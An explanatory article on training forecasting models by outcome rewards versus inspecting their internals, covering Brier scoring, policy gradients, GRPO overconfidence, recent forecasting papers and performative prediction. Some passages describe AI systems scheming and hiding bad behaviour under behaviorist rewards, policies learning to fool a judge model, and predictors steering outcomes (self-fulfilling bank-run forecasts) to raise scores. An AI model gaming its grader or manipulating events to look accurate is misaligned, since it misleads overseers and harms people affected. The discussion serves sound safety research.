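# Training a learned predictor by external reward, or inspecting its internals

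## What it means to train a predictor as a black box

In machine learning, a predictor is a trained model that takes an input and returns a forecast, often as a probability. Examples include spam filters, credit-scoring systems and language models that put odds on an election. One way to improve a predictor is to score its forecasts against what happened and let an automatic procedure adjust the model to raise the scores. The other is to look inside the model, work out how it arrives at its forecasts, and act on what is found. Most machine learning relies on scoring alone, which practitioners call training the model as a black box. The practice interests AI safety researchers because a good score does not show how the model produced its forecasts.

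A model might forecast floods for a town on a river. Each morning it takes in recent rainfall, the river's height upstream and the soil's wetness, and returns a single number, the probability that the river will overflow its banks before midnight. After the day ends, somebody checks the gauge and scores the forecast.

### The model and the loop around it

Most predictors of this sort are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. One unit of the flood model might multiply the rainfall reading by 0.8 and the soil reading by 0.5, add the results, and pass the sum along. The 0.8 and the 0.5 are weights, which are numbers stored in the model that change only during training. The sum is an activation, which the model recomputes from each morning's data and which rises in wet weather. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

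Training sets a predictor's weights automatically, adjusting them to improve a number. That number can be a loss, which measures how wrong a forecast was and should be as low as possible. A common loss for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a flood comes and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the flood comes and 0.49 if it does not. The number can also be a reward, which training tries to increase. The simplest way to get a reward is to put a minus sign in front of a loss. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel et al., 2025) trained a language model with 14 billion weights this way. The model read a question about a future event and gave one probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. Other rewards include the points in a video game or a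 person's rating of an answer.

A model's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has seen into what it does next. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define it as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. For the flood model, the history is the morning's data and the action is the number it reports, so its policy is just a forecasting rule. The term is more useful when a predictor acts before it answers. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on real events that have yet to happen, the agent first searches for evidence. Its search queries count as actions, the search results count as observations, and one score, which arrives after the event, covers the whole sequence. If the flood model could choose which upstream gauges to consult, its policy would include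 those choices as well as the forecast.

The outer loop is the training process that scores the model's outputs and changes its weights. It runs at different times from the model. In the morning, the model uses rainfall and river height to produce a forecast of 0.7 while its weights stay fixed. The next day, the outer loop compares that forecast with the gauge reading and adjusts the weights slightly. When the developers consider the model good enough, they switch off the outer loop, and the model continues to forecast without being scored.

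A model does not necessarily optimise whatever its training loop optimises. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls the training process the "base optimizer" and its product the "learned algorithm". The learned algorithm may be only a set of rules of thumb, or it may run its own search for options that do well by some standard, which is not guaranteed to match the loss. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly argues that reward strengthens the computation that came before it and does not automatically produce thoughts about reward. A reward of −0.09 shifts some weights in the flood model, and this can happen without the model ever representing the Brier score or the fact that it is being scored.

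### What "black box" describes

The phrase suggests a sealed container, and in training there usually isn't one. The developer of the flood model has every weight on disk and can print every activation. The outer loop even makes use of them: in the standard method it works out, for each weight, how the model's output would change if that weight moved slightly, and this calculation runs through all the activations on the way. But it is bookkeeping. It goes through whether or not anyone knows that the 0.8 has to do with rainfall, and the score depends only on the reported 0.7 and the reading at the gauge. "Black box" therefore describes how the trainer treats the model. (Somebody who queries a commercial model over the internet is in another position, since the company keeps the weights and the user could not read them even if he wished to.)

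Having a model's weights also doesn't mean being able to read them. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's assessment of entries to a contest on getting models to report what they have internally worked out, describes an extreme case. Many cryptographers think it plausible that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Roughly, this technique scrambles a program so that it runs as before but its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. If a model were scrambled this way, the paper points out, people could do essentially nothing with it except use it as a black box. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble models, but it isn't designed to make them readable.

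The theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, also encourages treating the system being trained as a black box. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a critique of the field's foundations, counts modelling environments rather than agents as one of the field's dogmas. A textbook problem specifies the situations, the available actions and the rewards, but not how the agent works inside.

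### Changing the reward, or examining the computation

Suppose the town is unhappy with its flood model because it cares far more about missed floods than about false alarms. The developer can change what the outer loop rewards, say by making errors on flood days count four times as much. If the true chance of a flood is 20 per cent, the forecast with the lowest expected loss then rises from 20 per cent, under the plain Brier score, to 50 per cent. Changing this one constant in the code changes the model's forecasts on most days of the year, without anyone inspecting its weights.

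Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of brain-like AI, gives a starker example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). Training the game-playing program AlphaZero with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss makes it better at winning, but the same training with the signs swapped makes it better at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

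A developer who trains a predictor by reward needs a measurable outcome. "Flood" has to mean something definite, such as water above a certain mark at a certain gauge. The gauge has to work, and its readings have to arrive soon enough to be useful. The developer also has to decide how to score unusual cases, such as answers that contain no readable probability. Turtel and colleagues gave these answers −1, the worst possible score, in one version of their reward. In another they gave −0.25, the same score that a forecast of 0.5 receives whether or not the event happens. To make this choice, a developer has to judge which behaviour is worse but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

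The alternative is to examine what the model computes. Imagine two flood models with the same record over ten years. One relies on the wetness of the soil. The other relies mostly on the date, because every flood in its training data happened to fall in March. The scores cannot separate them until a flood comes in some other month. A developer who could trace the forecasts back through the activations could separate them today, without waiting for any outcome. (Feeding both models a false date would work as well, and requires no inspection, but only a developer who already suspected the date would think of trying it.)

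Inspection requires a method for interpreting activations, meaning a justified way to get from a column of numbers to a statement such as "this one tracks soaked ground". Researchers have several such methods, including probes, which are small classifiers fitted to the activations. Some hope to use these methods to steer a model as well as to check it. Goodfire's *intentional design*, a statement of plans by an interpretability company, describes an effort to use them to guide the values that models acquire. The need for a method is harder to meet than external reward's need for an outcome. Anyone can read a river gauge, but a claim about what an activation stands for is itself a hypothesis that needs testing.

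### Where the approach comes from

Designers of learning agents noticed early that choosing a reward is itself a problem. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) described a designer who must translate their own goals into goals for an agent. They called finding the best translation the optimal reward problem. Their method adjusted the reward function while the agent was running, and it improved the rewards of agents with various limitations. For these agents, the designer's own goal was not the best reward available.

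In AI safety this programme is called reward engineering, a term Paul Christiano (2016) took from Daniel Dewey in *Reward engineering*. Christiano noticed that several successful techniques replace an objective that is hard to optimise with a more convenient proxy supplied by a machine learning system. Temporal difference learning, for instance, trains today's prediction about the distant future towards tomorrow's. A flood model could use Tuesday's forecast for Friday to correct Monday's forecast for Friday, without waiting for Friday's outcome. Christiano expected the pattern to matter most where the true objective is a human judgement that takes too much effort to collect every time. He proposed training a learner to predict what people would say and using its predictions as the reward. He made modest claims for the approach and doubted whether reward engineering was a distinct category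 of research.

Leike and colleagues turned the idea into a research agenda two years later. In their approach, called reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from that feedback to score behaviour as the user would, and reinforcement learning trains the agent's policy on those scores. The design separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. It assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

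They concede that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, and a flood forecast is close to being one. To grade the answer "yes" in the morning, a judge would have to know whether the river will rise, which is what the model is meant to predict. Waiting solves this for the flood model, since grading is trivial by midnight, but it doesn't help with a question that never resolves or that takes forty years to resolve.

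Leike and colleagues also write that whoever understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. Given the distinction between base optimizer and learned algorithm, this claim goes too far, because understanding the reward means understanding the training loop, not the algorithm it produces. However, they do not rely on this claim alone, and they list interpretability among the ways to establish that a trained agent deserves trust.

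These proposals all use an external reward, which a trainer computes only from outputs, actions and outcomes, and never from the model's internal states. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls such rewards "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that (in his admitted caricature) refused to discuss thoughts and feelings and studied only visible behaviour. The Brier reward is external, and so is a reward model trained on thousands of human ratings. However complex it is, the reward model takes in the text that the language model wrote and returns a number, without access to the computation that produced the text. Byrnes holds that almost every reward in the literature is of this kind, and that such rewards will eventually produce systems that hide their bad behaviour.

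Some rewards do depend on an agent's internal predictions, such as a curiosity bonus for encountering something the agent failed to predict. Byrnes thinks this particular bonus makes alignment harder, so a reward isn't necessarily safer because it depends on internals. His main example of such a reward comes from the human brain. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), he describes a person who realises, an hour after hearing a puzzling remark, that it was a compliment. The person feels pleasure at that moment although nothing outside has changed, so on Byrnes's account, thinking alone has triggered the reward. He acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute how far the brain relies on reinforcement learning.

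### Why trainers favour it

External reward is convenient because it requires no theory of the model. The Brier reward is a one-line formula, and it is the same whether the forecasts come from a neural network, a linear regression or a committee of hydrologists. Christiano thought reward engineering "relatively robust to changes in AI techniques", and gave this as a reason to work on it before anyone knew what advanced systems would look like. Leike and colleagues also see an advantage in being able to use a more capable agent in the same set-up. Knowledge of a model's internals is harder to apply to later models. If a researcher discovers which activation tracks soaked ground in this year's flood model, next year's model may have no such activation, or may have it somewhere else.

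The approach also improves measured performance, and has done so repeatedly in forecasting. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a position paper, calls outcomes the most direct source of reward and credits the work of Turtel and colleagues with improvements of 5 to 10 per cent in the Brier score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, mentions a model with 14 billion weights that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and gave probabilities that agreed better with how often the events occurred. The *FutureWorld* experiment trained agents for eight consecutive days, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and found that the training could improve their forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends the method from single forecasts to an agent that researches a question over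 several dates, and uses the eventual outcome to train its decisions at each date.

The position paper qualifies its recommendation with a warning that, after enough training on outcomes, a model may start to give forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent. The paper treats such forecasts as a likely sign that the model is not searching and reasoning properly, which is a guess about the model's internals based on its outputs. The suggested remedies include stopping the training early, which a developer can do without checking whether the guess is right.

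## How scoring a predictor turns it into a reinforcement learning system

The flood model's Brier reward is R = −(p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if there is a flood and 0 if there isn't. Once the outcome is known, the best report is always 0 or 1. But the model has to report in the morning, when a flood is only more or less likely, so a trainer cares about which report gets the highest average reward.

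### Why the Brier reward favours honest forecasts

Let q be the true probability of a flood, given everything the model can see that morning. With probability q the river floods and the reward is −(1 − p)². With probability 1 − q the day stays dry and the reward is −p². The expected reward is therefore

E[R] = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the model's report. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model reports the true probability. On a morning when q is 0.3, the expected reward is −0.21 for a report of 0.3, −0.25 for a report of 0.1 or 0.5, −0.30 for a report of 0, and −0.70 for a report of 1.

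Statisticians call a score strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to maximise its expected value. Many sensible-looking scores are improper. If the reward were −|p − y|, its expected value at q = 0.3 would be −(0.3 + 0.4p), and the model would do best by reporting 0. The reward that counted errors on flood days four times was also improper, which is why it moved the best report away from the true probability. The best-known proper alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If a flood occurs after a model put its chance at 0.1 per cent, the model loses about 1 point under the Brier score and 6.9 under the logarithmic score, whose losses have no upper limit.

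The derivation treats q as fixed, which is wrong if the forecast changes the chance of a flood. It also leaves open how much the model knows. *AlphaBet* splits a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, the loss from not using available evidence, and a reporting gap, the loss from misreporting what its evidence supports. Suppose an upstream gauge reads high on 40 per cent of mornings, when the chance of a flood is 60 per cent, and low on the rest, when it is 10 per cent. A model that doesn't use the gauge does best by reporting 30 per cent every day, which gives an average loss of 0.21. A model that uses it can reduce its loss to 0.15, so the information gap is 0.06. If the model without the gauge also reports 50 per cent instead of 30, it adds a reporting gap of 0.04. The score penalises both gaps, but the total alone isn't enough to tell which of them training has reduced.

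### Two ways to learn from a score

In supervised learning, the trainer differentiates the score. Suppose the model forecasts a 0.7 chance of rain and the day stays dry. The derivative of −(p − y)² with respect to p is 2(y − p), here −1.4, so a slightly lower forecast would have scored better. The chain rule carries this derivative back through the network to give each weight its own small correction. The calculation treats y as a constant, a 0 that the trainer read from a file. The method requires the forecast to vary smoothly with the weights.

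The forecast that a language model writes out doesn't vary smoothly. The model produces one piece of text after another, drawing each at random from a list of candidates with probabilities attached, and a tiny change in a weight can't turn "30%" into "30.001%". It can only make "30%" a little more or less likely. The policy gradient works with these likelihoods. Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and R(a) the reward which that answer earns. The expected reward is the sum of π(a)R(a) over all possible answers. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a), the gradient of the expected reward is the average of

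R(a) ∇ log π(a)

over the answers that the model itself produces. So the trainer samples an answer, obtains its reward, and moves the weights along this expression. Nobody has to differentiate the reward. It enters as a bare number, and it could come from a person's rating as easily as from a formula.

Suppose a model can give only two answers, 30 per cent and 70 per cent, and gives them equally often. If the day stays dry, their rewards are −0.09 and −0.49. Both are negative, so the rule makes whichever answer it samples less likely, but it lowers the probability of 70 per cent much more, and over many samples the weights drift towards 30 per cent. Trainers reduce this back-and-forth by subtracting a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of −0.29. The rewards become +0.20 and −0.20, so either sample moves the weights towards 30 per cent. Subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't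 change the average update, because probabilities always sum to one and the baseline multiplied by ∇ log π(a) therefore averages to zero. Many trainers of language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline.

The two rules also reinforce different things. A supervised update changes only how the weights produce the number p. A policy-gradient update makes a well-rewarded answer more likely, whether the reward came from good evidence, luck, a grader's mistake or, for a question that is still open, the forecast's own effect on the event. If the answer includes search queries and a page of reasoning, the update reinforces every word of them.

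Developers therefore try to block unwanted ways of getting reward. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a search agent on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and hid the tools that would have let it see and copy the market's price. Training can also fail to reward a useful action. One version of the *AlphaBet* agent carries a notebook from one forecast date to the next, but its trainers reward each date separately, so the agent gets no credit for writing a note that helps it a month later.

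### The forecaster as a reinforcement learning system

The flood model fits the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem when the forecast is the action and the Brier score is the reward. An action doesn't have to move a robot arm or a chess piece, so a system that only states probabilities becomes a reinforcement learning system once somebody trains it this way, even if each episode lasts a single step.

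The river gauge and the Brier formula are fixed. Other parts of such a system may be learned, and their errors then affect the training.

Where no simple measurement can score a prediction, a reward model does so instead. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster trained on questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025. Free-text answers need a judge because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". The team used a small language model to decide whether each answer matched the truth. When they checked its decisions by hand, at least 95 per cent were right. When the judge is wrong, a wrong answer earns a reward or a right one loses it, and a policy can learn to produce the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

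A value function estimates the reward still to come from a given situation. Errors in it do little harm when it is used as a baseline, because any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged, and a bad one only adds noise. Errors do more harm when it is used as a training target. In temporal difference learning, Monday's forecast for Friday is trained to match Tuesday's, so if Tuesday's is ten points too high, Monday's will be too, until Friday's outcomes have corrected the later forecasts.

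A world model predicts the results of each possible action, so the system can test plans without carrying them out. Its errors matter most when a planner searches through thousands of plans for the best one. The search tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

A world model can be useful for planning without being a replica of the world. MuZero, a game-playing program that Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2019, first turns the position on the board, or the recent frames of an Atari game, into a list of numbers. A second network takes this list and a candidate move, and predicts the reward for the move and a new list for the situation after it. A third network estimates from any such list how good the situation is and which moves are promising. Training adjusts all three networks together so that the predicted rewards, values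 and moves match the results of later play and search. It does not require the lists to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero still equalled AlphaZero, which plans with the actual rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

Christopher Grimm and colleagues set out the general idea in 2020 as the value equivalence principle. A planner uses its world model to calculate, for each action, the immediate reward plus the expected value of the situation that follows. Two world models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they give the same results in that calculation, even if they differ in every other way.

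Suppose the town has a sluice gate and uses a world model to plan when to open it. The model may treat a morning with soaked soil and a low river the same as a morning with dry soil and a high river, if each gate setting leads to the same expected damage on both. Someone who inspected the model's internals might then find no representation of how wet the soil is. Adding policies and value functions to the two sets reduces the number of world models that qualify, until in the limit only a correct description of the environment remains. A system trained on one narrow reward is far from that limit.

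### One outcome per question

A proper score favours honest reports on average, but the trainer sees only one outcome for each question. In the earlier example, the chance of a flood that morning is 30 per cent. If the day stays dry, an honest report scores 0.07 better than a report of 40 per cent. If the river floods, it scores 0.13 worse. The honest report is therefore better by just 0.01 on average, while the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09 from one morning to the next. A trainer would need more than 300 such mornings for the average advantage to reach two standard errors, and about 1,300 to distinguish 30 per cent from 35 by the same standard.

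World events don't repeat like this, so a trainer has to rely on lessons carrying over from one question to another. Training is easier in mathematics and programming, the usual subjects for this method, because the correct answer to a problem is correct every time. Yes-or-no forecasting questions are especially noisy because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, bad reasoning has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

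Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division gives every question an update of similar size, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it also pushes a model towards overconfidence when outcomes are uncertain.

For example, suppose the sampled reports on the 30 per cent morning cluster closely around the honest 0.3. The slope of the Brier score there is 2 × 0.7 on a flood day and 2 × 0.3 on a dry day, so small differences between reports change the reward more than twice as much on a flood day. Flood days are rarer, and without this extra weight the forecast would sink. Dividing by the spread removes the extra weight. By a formula that *AlphaBet* derives for large groups, the updates then move the reports towards about 16 per cent. By the time the reports reach 16 per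 cent, the target has dropped to about 7, and so on towards zero. With more than two possible outcomes, the same division can instead flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

The update rule alone can produce extreme forecasts like those that the position paper on massive training of forecasters attributed to poor searching and reasoning. The remedy is to delete a division from the training code.

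### Training on real events

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* compared the standard GRPO rule with several alternatives. The team took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picked a random date while each was open, and gave its 14-billion-weight model news headlines from before that date. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts lay in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. One answer ended with "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". When the team removed the division by the standard deviation, the share fell to 7.9 per cent, but some answers switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence and others broke up into fragments.

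In response, the team reduced the reward for answers that contained stray foreign-language passages or gibberish, or that lacked an explanation, and could increase it for a good explanation. They also limited the length of answers and presented the questions in chronological order. They showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcome.

Adding reward terms of this kind to a proper score could in principle change which forecasting policy is best. *AlphaBet* proves that penalties for bad formatting do not change it, provided that valid answers receive no penalty and some policy can forecast optimally while always giving valid answers. Extending this result to bonuses for good explanations requires the stronger assumption that the best forecast can always come with a top-rated explanation.

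For the final system, the team added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles, switched to an algorithm with a learned baseline, and combined seven forecasts per question. The system's Brier score on 1,265 test questions was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1, and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The same algorithm trained on only the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199, so part of the improvement came from changes to the original recipe. Every test forecast came after the last training question had resolved, and the team removed test questions whose headlines gave away later news.

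The trained model did worse than the market overall, but its predictions still added some information to the market's. In a simulation that bet on one share per question, the model made $52 profit on stakes of $433. Almost all of the profit came from questions to which the market gave a probability between 40 and 60 per cent. On questions where the market was confident, the model's bets did no better than chance.

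Some of the same researchers later used outcome rewards to train a model with 32 billion weights. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training improved the model's Brier score by 27 per cent and halved its calibration error. The trained model also outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many weights.

The forecasting company Mantic described a larger effort in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen before a given date. Research agents prepared a briefing for each question. The model used the briefing to propose several scenarios, each with its own probability distribution over dates, and took its final probability from their weighted sum. Training raised the model's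 score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. This put it marginally above the leading general models in the comparison. Without the briefings and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points.

Mantic also tried the logarithmic score as the reward and found training less stable than with the Brier score, although both are strictly proper. The company thinks this is probably because the Brier score is bounded, so a few very bad forecasts can't dominate an update.

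The 7-point gain may overstate how much training improved the model's forecasting. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have learned facts about 2025 from the training outcomes that helped it on the test. The Polymarket experiment's rule on dates prevents this.

*AlphaBet* trained a research agent with 106 billion weights on 1,028 events from Polymarket and tested it on events from March to May 2026. On one benchmark, the share of questions where its favourite outcome came true rose from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all the options, so the figures aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.) *AlphaBet* also swapped evidence between the trained and untrained models,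 and found that the trained one was better both at collecting evidence and at turning it into probabilities. Restoring the division by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse, but the model still picked the right favourite about as often, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the fault.

### Rewarding an answer together with its confidence

Many questions need a name or a number as the answer, along with a probability that it is correct. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing or by sounding sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence c along with its answer and subtracted the Brier loss from the usual reward. The reward is then 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability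 s of being correct, the expected reward is highest when c = s, where it equals s². Because s² rises with s, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence, while an honest answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right would average −0.21. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score brings the problem back, even with the correctness term. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right would gain 0.30 on average for correctness but lose 0.61 on the logarithmic term, so it would score worse than a deliberate error. The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore covers only bounded scores.

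The team trained a model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
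|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On unfamiliar questions the calibration error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Telling the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty, without retraining it, reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

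Damani and colleagues also tried to estimate confidence from the model's internals. They fitted a linear probe to the last layer of the correctness-only model to predict whether each answer was right. The probe's calibration error was 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the other datasets, clearly worse than the retrained model's. The external reward worked better here, but one simple probe on one layer is a weak test of inspection.

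Chandak and colleagues started from the same combined reward, which they call the Brier score. On a hard question, the model's best guess may have a 10 per cent chance of being right, and it then earns 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. The difference is too small to encourage guessing, and after training the model answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time. The team then added one point for each correct answer, which raised the average reward for that guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its true confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers, accuracy rose, and the Brier score was no worse.

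The team drew its questions from about 248,000 news articles, and the choice of questions mattered as much as the reward. More than 40 per cent of the questions that passed the first checks contained their answers. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Rewriting and filtering left 52,183 questions. The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, has 8 billion weights but had a better Brier score on 302 later questions than a general model with 120 billion. The version for the 2026 ICML conference, retitled *Curating the Future*, gives more prominence to the filtering.

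The forecasts scored better after training, but they did not become more consistent in every way. *OpenForecaster*, the team's informal account of the project, reports seven tests of logical consistency on long-range forecasts. Violations fell on six. On the seventh, which checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, violations rose by 46 per cent on one measure. The reward scores each question separately, so it doesn't penalise contradictions between answers.

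### A proper reward that made calibration worse

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained language models to state, at points during an American football game, the probability that a team would win. When they rewarded each forecast with its Brier score against the final result, calibration got worse. They attributed this partly to noise. If a team in a given position wins 30 per cent of the time, any single result is 0 or 1, at least 30 percentage points from the true probability, and the update pulls the forecast towards that result.

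To fix this, they changed the target from the game's result to the share of past games in which teams in a similar position went on to win. With 100 such games and a true rate of 30 per cent, that share will usually fall within about 5 percentage points of the true rate. A model with 7 billion weights, trained with a reward based on this share to state its forecast directly, became as well calibrated as the betting market.

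The remedy requires many comparable cases, which are available for football but mostly not for elections or coups. A table of past win rates reached the same Brier score as the trained model, so on this task the language model had learned roughly what the table contained.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* and *Future-as-Label* both report better calibration after training on single outcomes, so Singh and colleagues' claim that such rewards damage calibration in practice is too broad. Football may be an unusually hard case because all the plays in one game share one final result, so thousands of scored forecasts can depend on a few dozen independent outcomes.

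The researchers traced the rest of the damage to the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its forecast. The policy gradient spreads the credit for a lucky forecast over every word that preceded it, and in their experiments this made the reasoning incoherent. Having the model forecast without reasoning avoided the problem. A gradient mask also avoided it, by letting the update change how the model states its final probability while giving the reasoning no credit or blame. With the mask, the model still wrote a chain of thought, and its forecast followed from that reasoning.

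## When the forecast changes the outcome

The proof that the Brier reward favours honest forecasts fails when people act on a forecast in ways that change the outcome. If the town opens its sluice gate on mornings when the forecast is high, a high forecast makes a flood less likely. A forecast can also cause the event it predicts, as when a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail starts the withdrawals that ruin it. The predictor can then raise its score either by predicting outcomes more accurately or by issuing forecasts that make outcomes easier to predict.

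### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, described the problem in his 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. In the story, people set up a forecasting system to be as accurate as possible, and it ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a later collection of cases, quotes some lines from the story, including one that describes endless oppression as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

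John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a predictor would by default look for forecasts that stay true once people read them. He imagined a stock analyst about to publish a column calling a company overvalued. The analyst realises that the column would make investors sell until the company was no longer overvalued, and so looks for a column that would still be true after publication. Maxwell thought somebody would have to build this search as an extra procedure. A trained model turns an input into an output, and its own forecast is not part of the input. If its training data includes facts about itself, it treats them like facts about anything else.

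Evan Hubinger replied that a model which learned enough about the world to represent itself would probably use the same machinery for predicting and for representing its own predictions, because training favours simple models. Lukas Finnveden objected that if people react to a model's forecasts, and the trainer then computes the loss from what happened, training will select models whose forecasts come true after the reaction. Maxwell answered that this was closer to reinforcement learning and not the design he had in mind. Finnveden agreed that a model trained only on past events, and then frozen, would probably not behave this way. By the end they disagreed about very little, since the answer depended on whether the forecasts could affect the data used to score them.

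Vanessa Kosoy gave an example in which a forecaster settles on a self-fulfilling forecast without aiming for one or accounting for any effect its predictions might have. On each round the forecaster predicts either A or B, choosing at random in proportion to its estimate of how often each occurs. When it predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. If it starts by predicting A half the time, A will happen on 49.5 per cent of rounds, so it lowers its estimate, predicts A less often, and eventually predicts only B.

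Maxwell accepted a similar possibility in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. Operators might repeatedly ask a predictor the same question, while its input data included its last answer and how people had responded. Its answer would change each time until it gave one that remained true after people had heard it.

### Accurate forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

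Let f(p) be the true probability of an event once a forecaster has published the forecast p. The expected Brier reward becomes

E[R] = −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second measures how uncertain the outcome remains, and it is closest to zero when the event is almost sure to happen or almost sure not to. The forecaster could ignore this term while it was constant, but now the forecast changes it.

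Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this situation performative prediction in 2020 and distinguished two standards for a good model. Applied to forecasts, a forecast is performatively optimal if it maximises the expression above, so that no other forecast has a higher expected score once its own effect is counted. A forecast p* is performatively stable if no other report would have a higher expected score with the true probability held at f(p*). Under a strictly proper score, a forecast is stable only if it is a fixed point, p* = f(p*), which means it is accurate after people have reacted to it.

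Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, most depositors stay calm and the true risk is 10 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or more, depositors start a run and the true risk is 98 per cent. Both 10 and 98 per cent are fixed points, because publishing either number makes it the true risk. The expected reward is −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09 for the lower forecast and −0.98 × 0.02 = −0.0196 for the higher, so a forecaster that maximises reward forecasts 98 per cent. That forecast is accurate, so a check against past outcomes would reveal no problem, even though the forecast caused the run that makes the bank likely to fail.

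Some situations have no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecast of 70 per cent or less is too low, because those patients don't get the extra care and 90 per cent of them die. Any higher forecast is too high, because the extra care reduces the death rate to 20 per cent.

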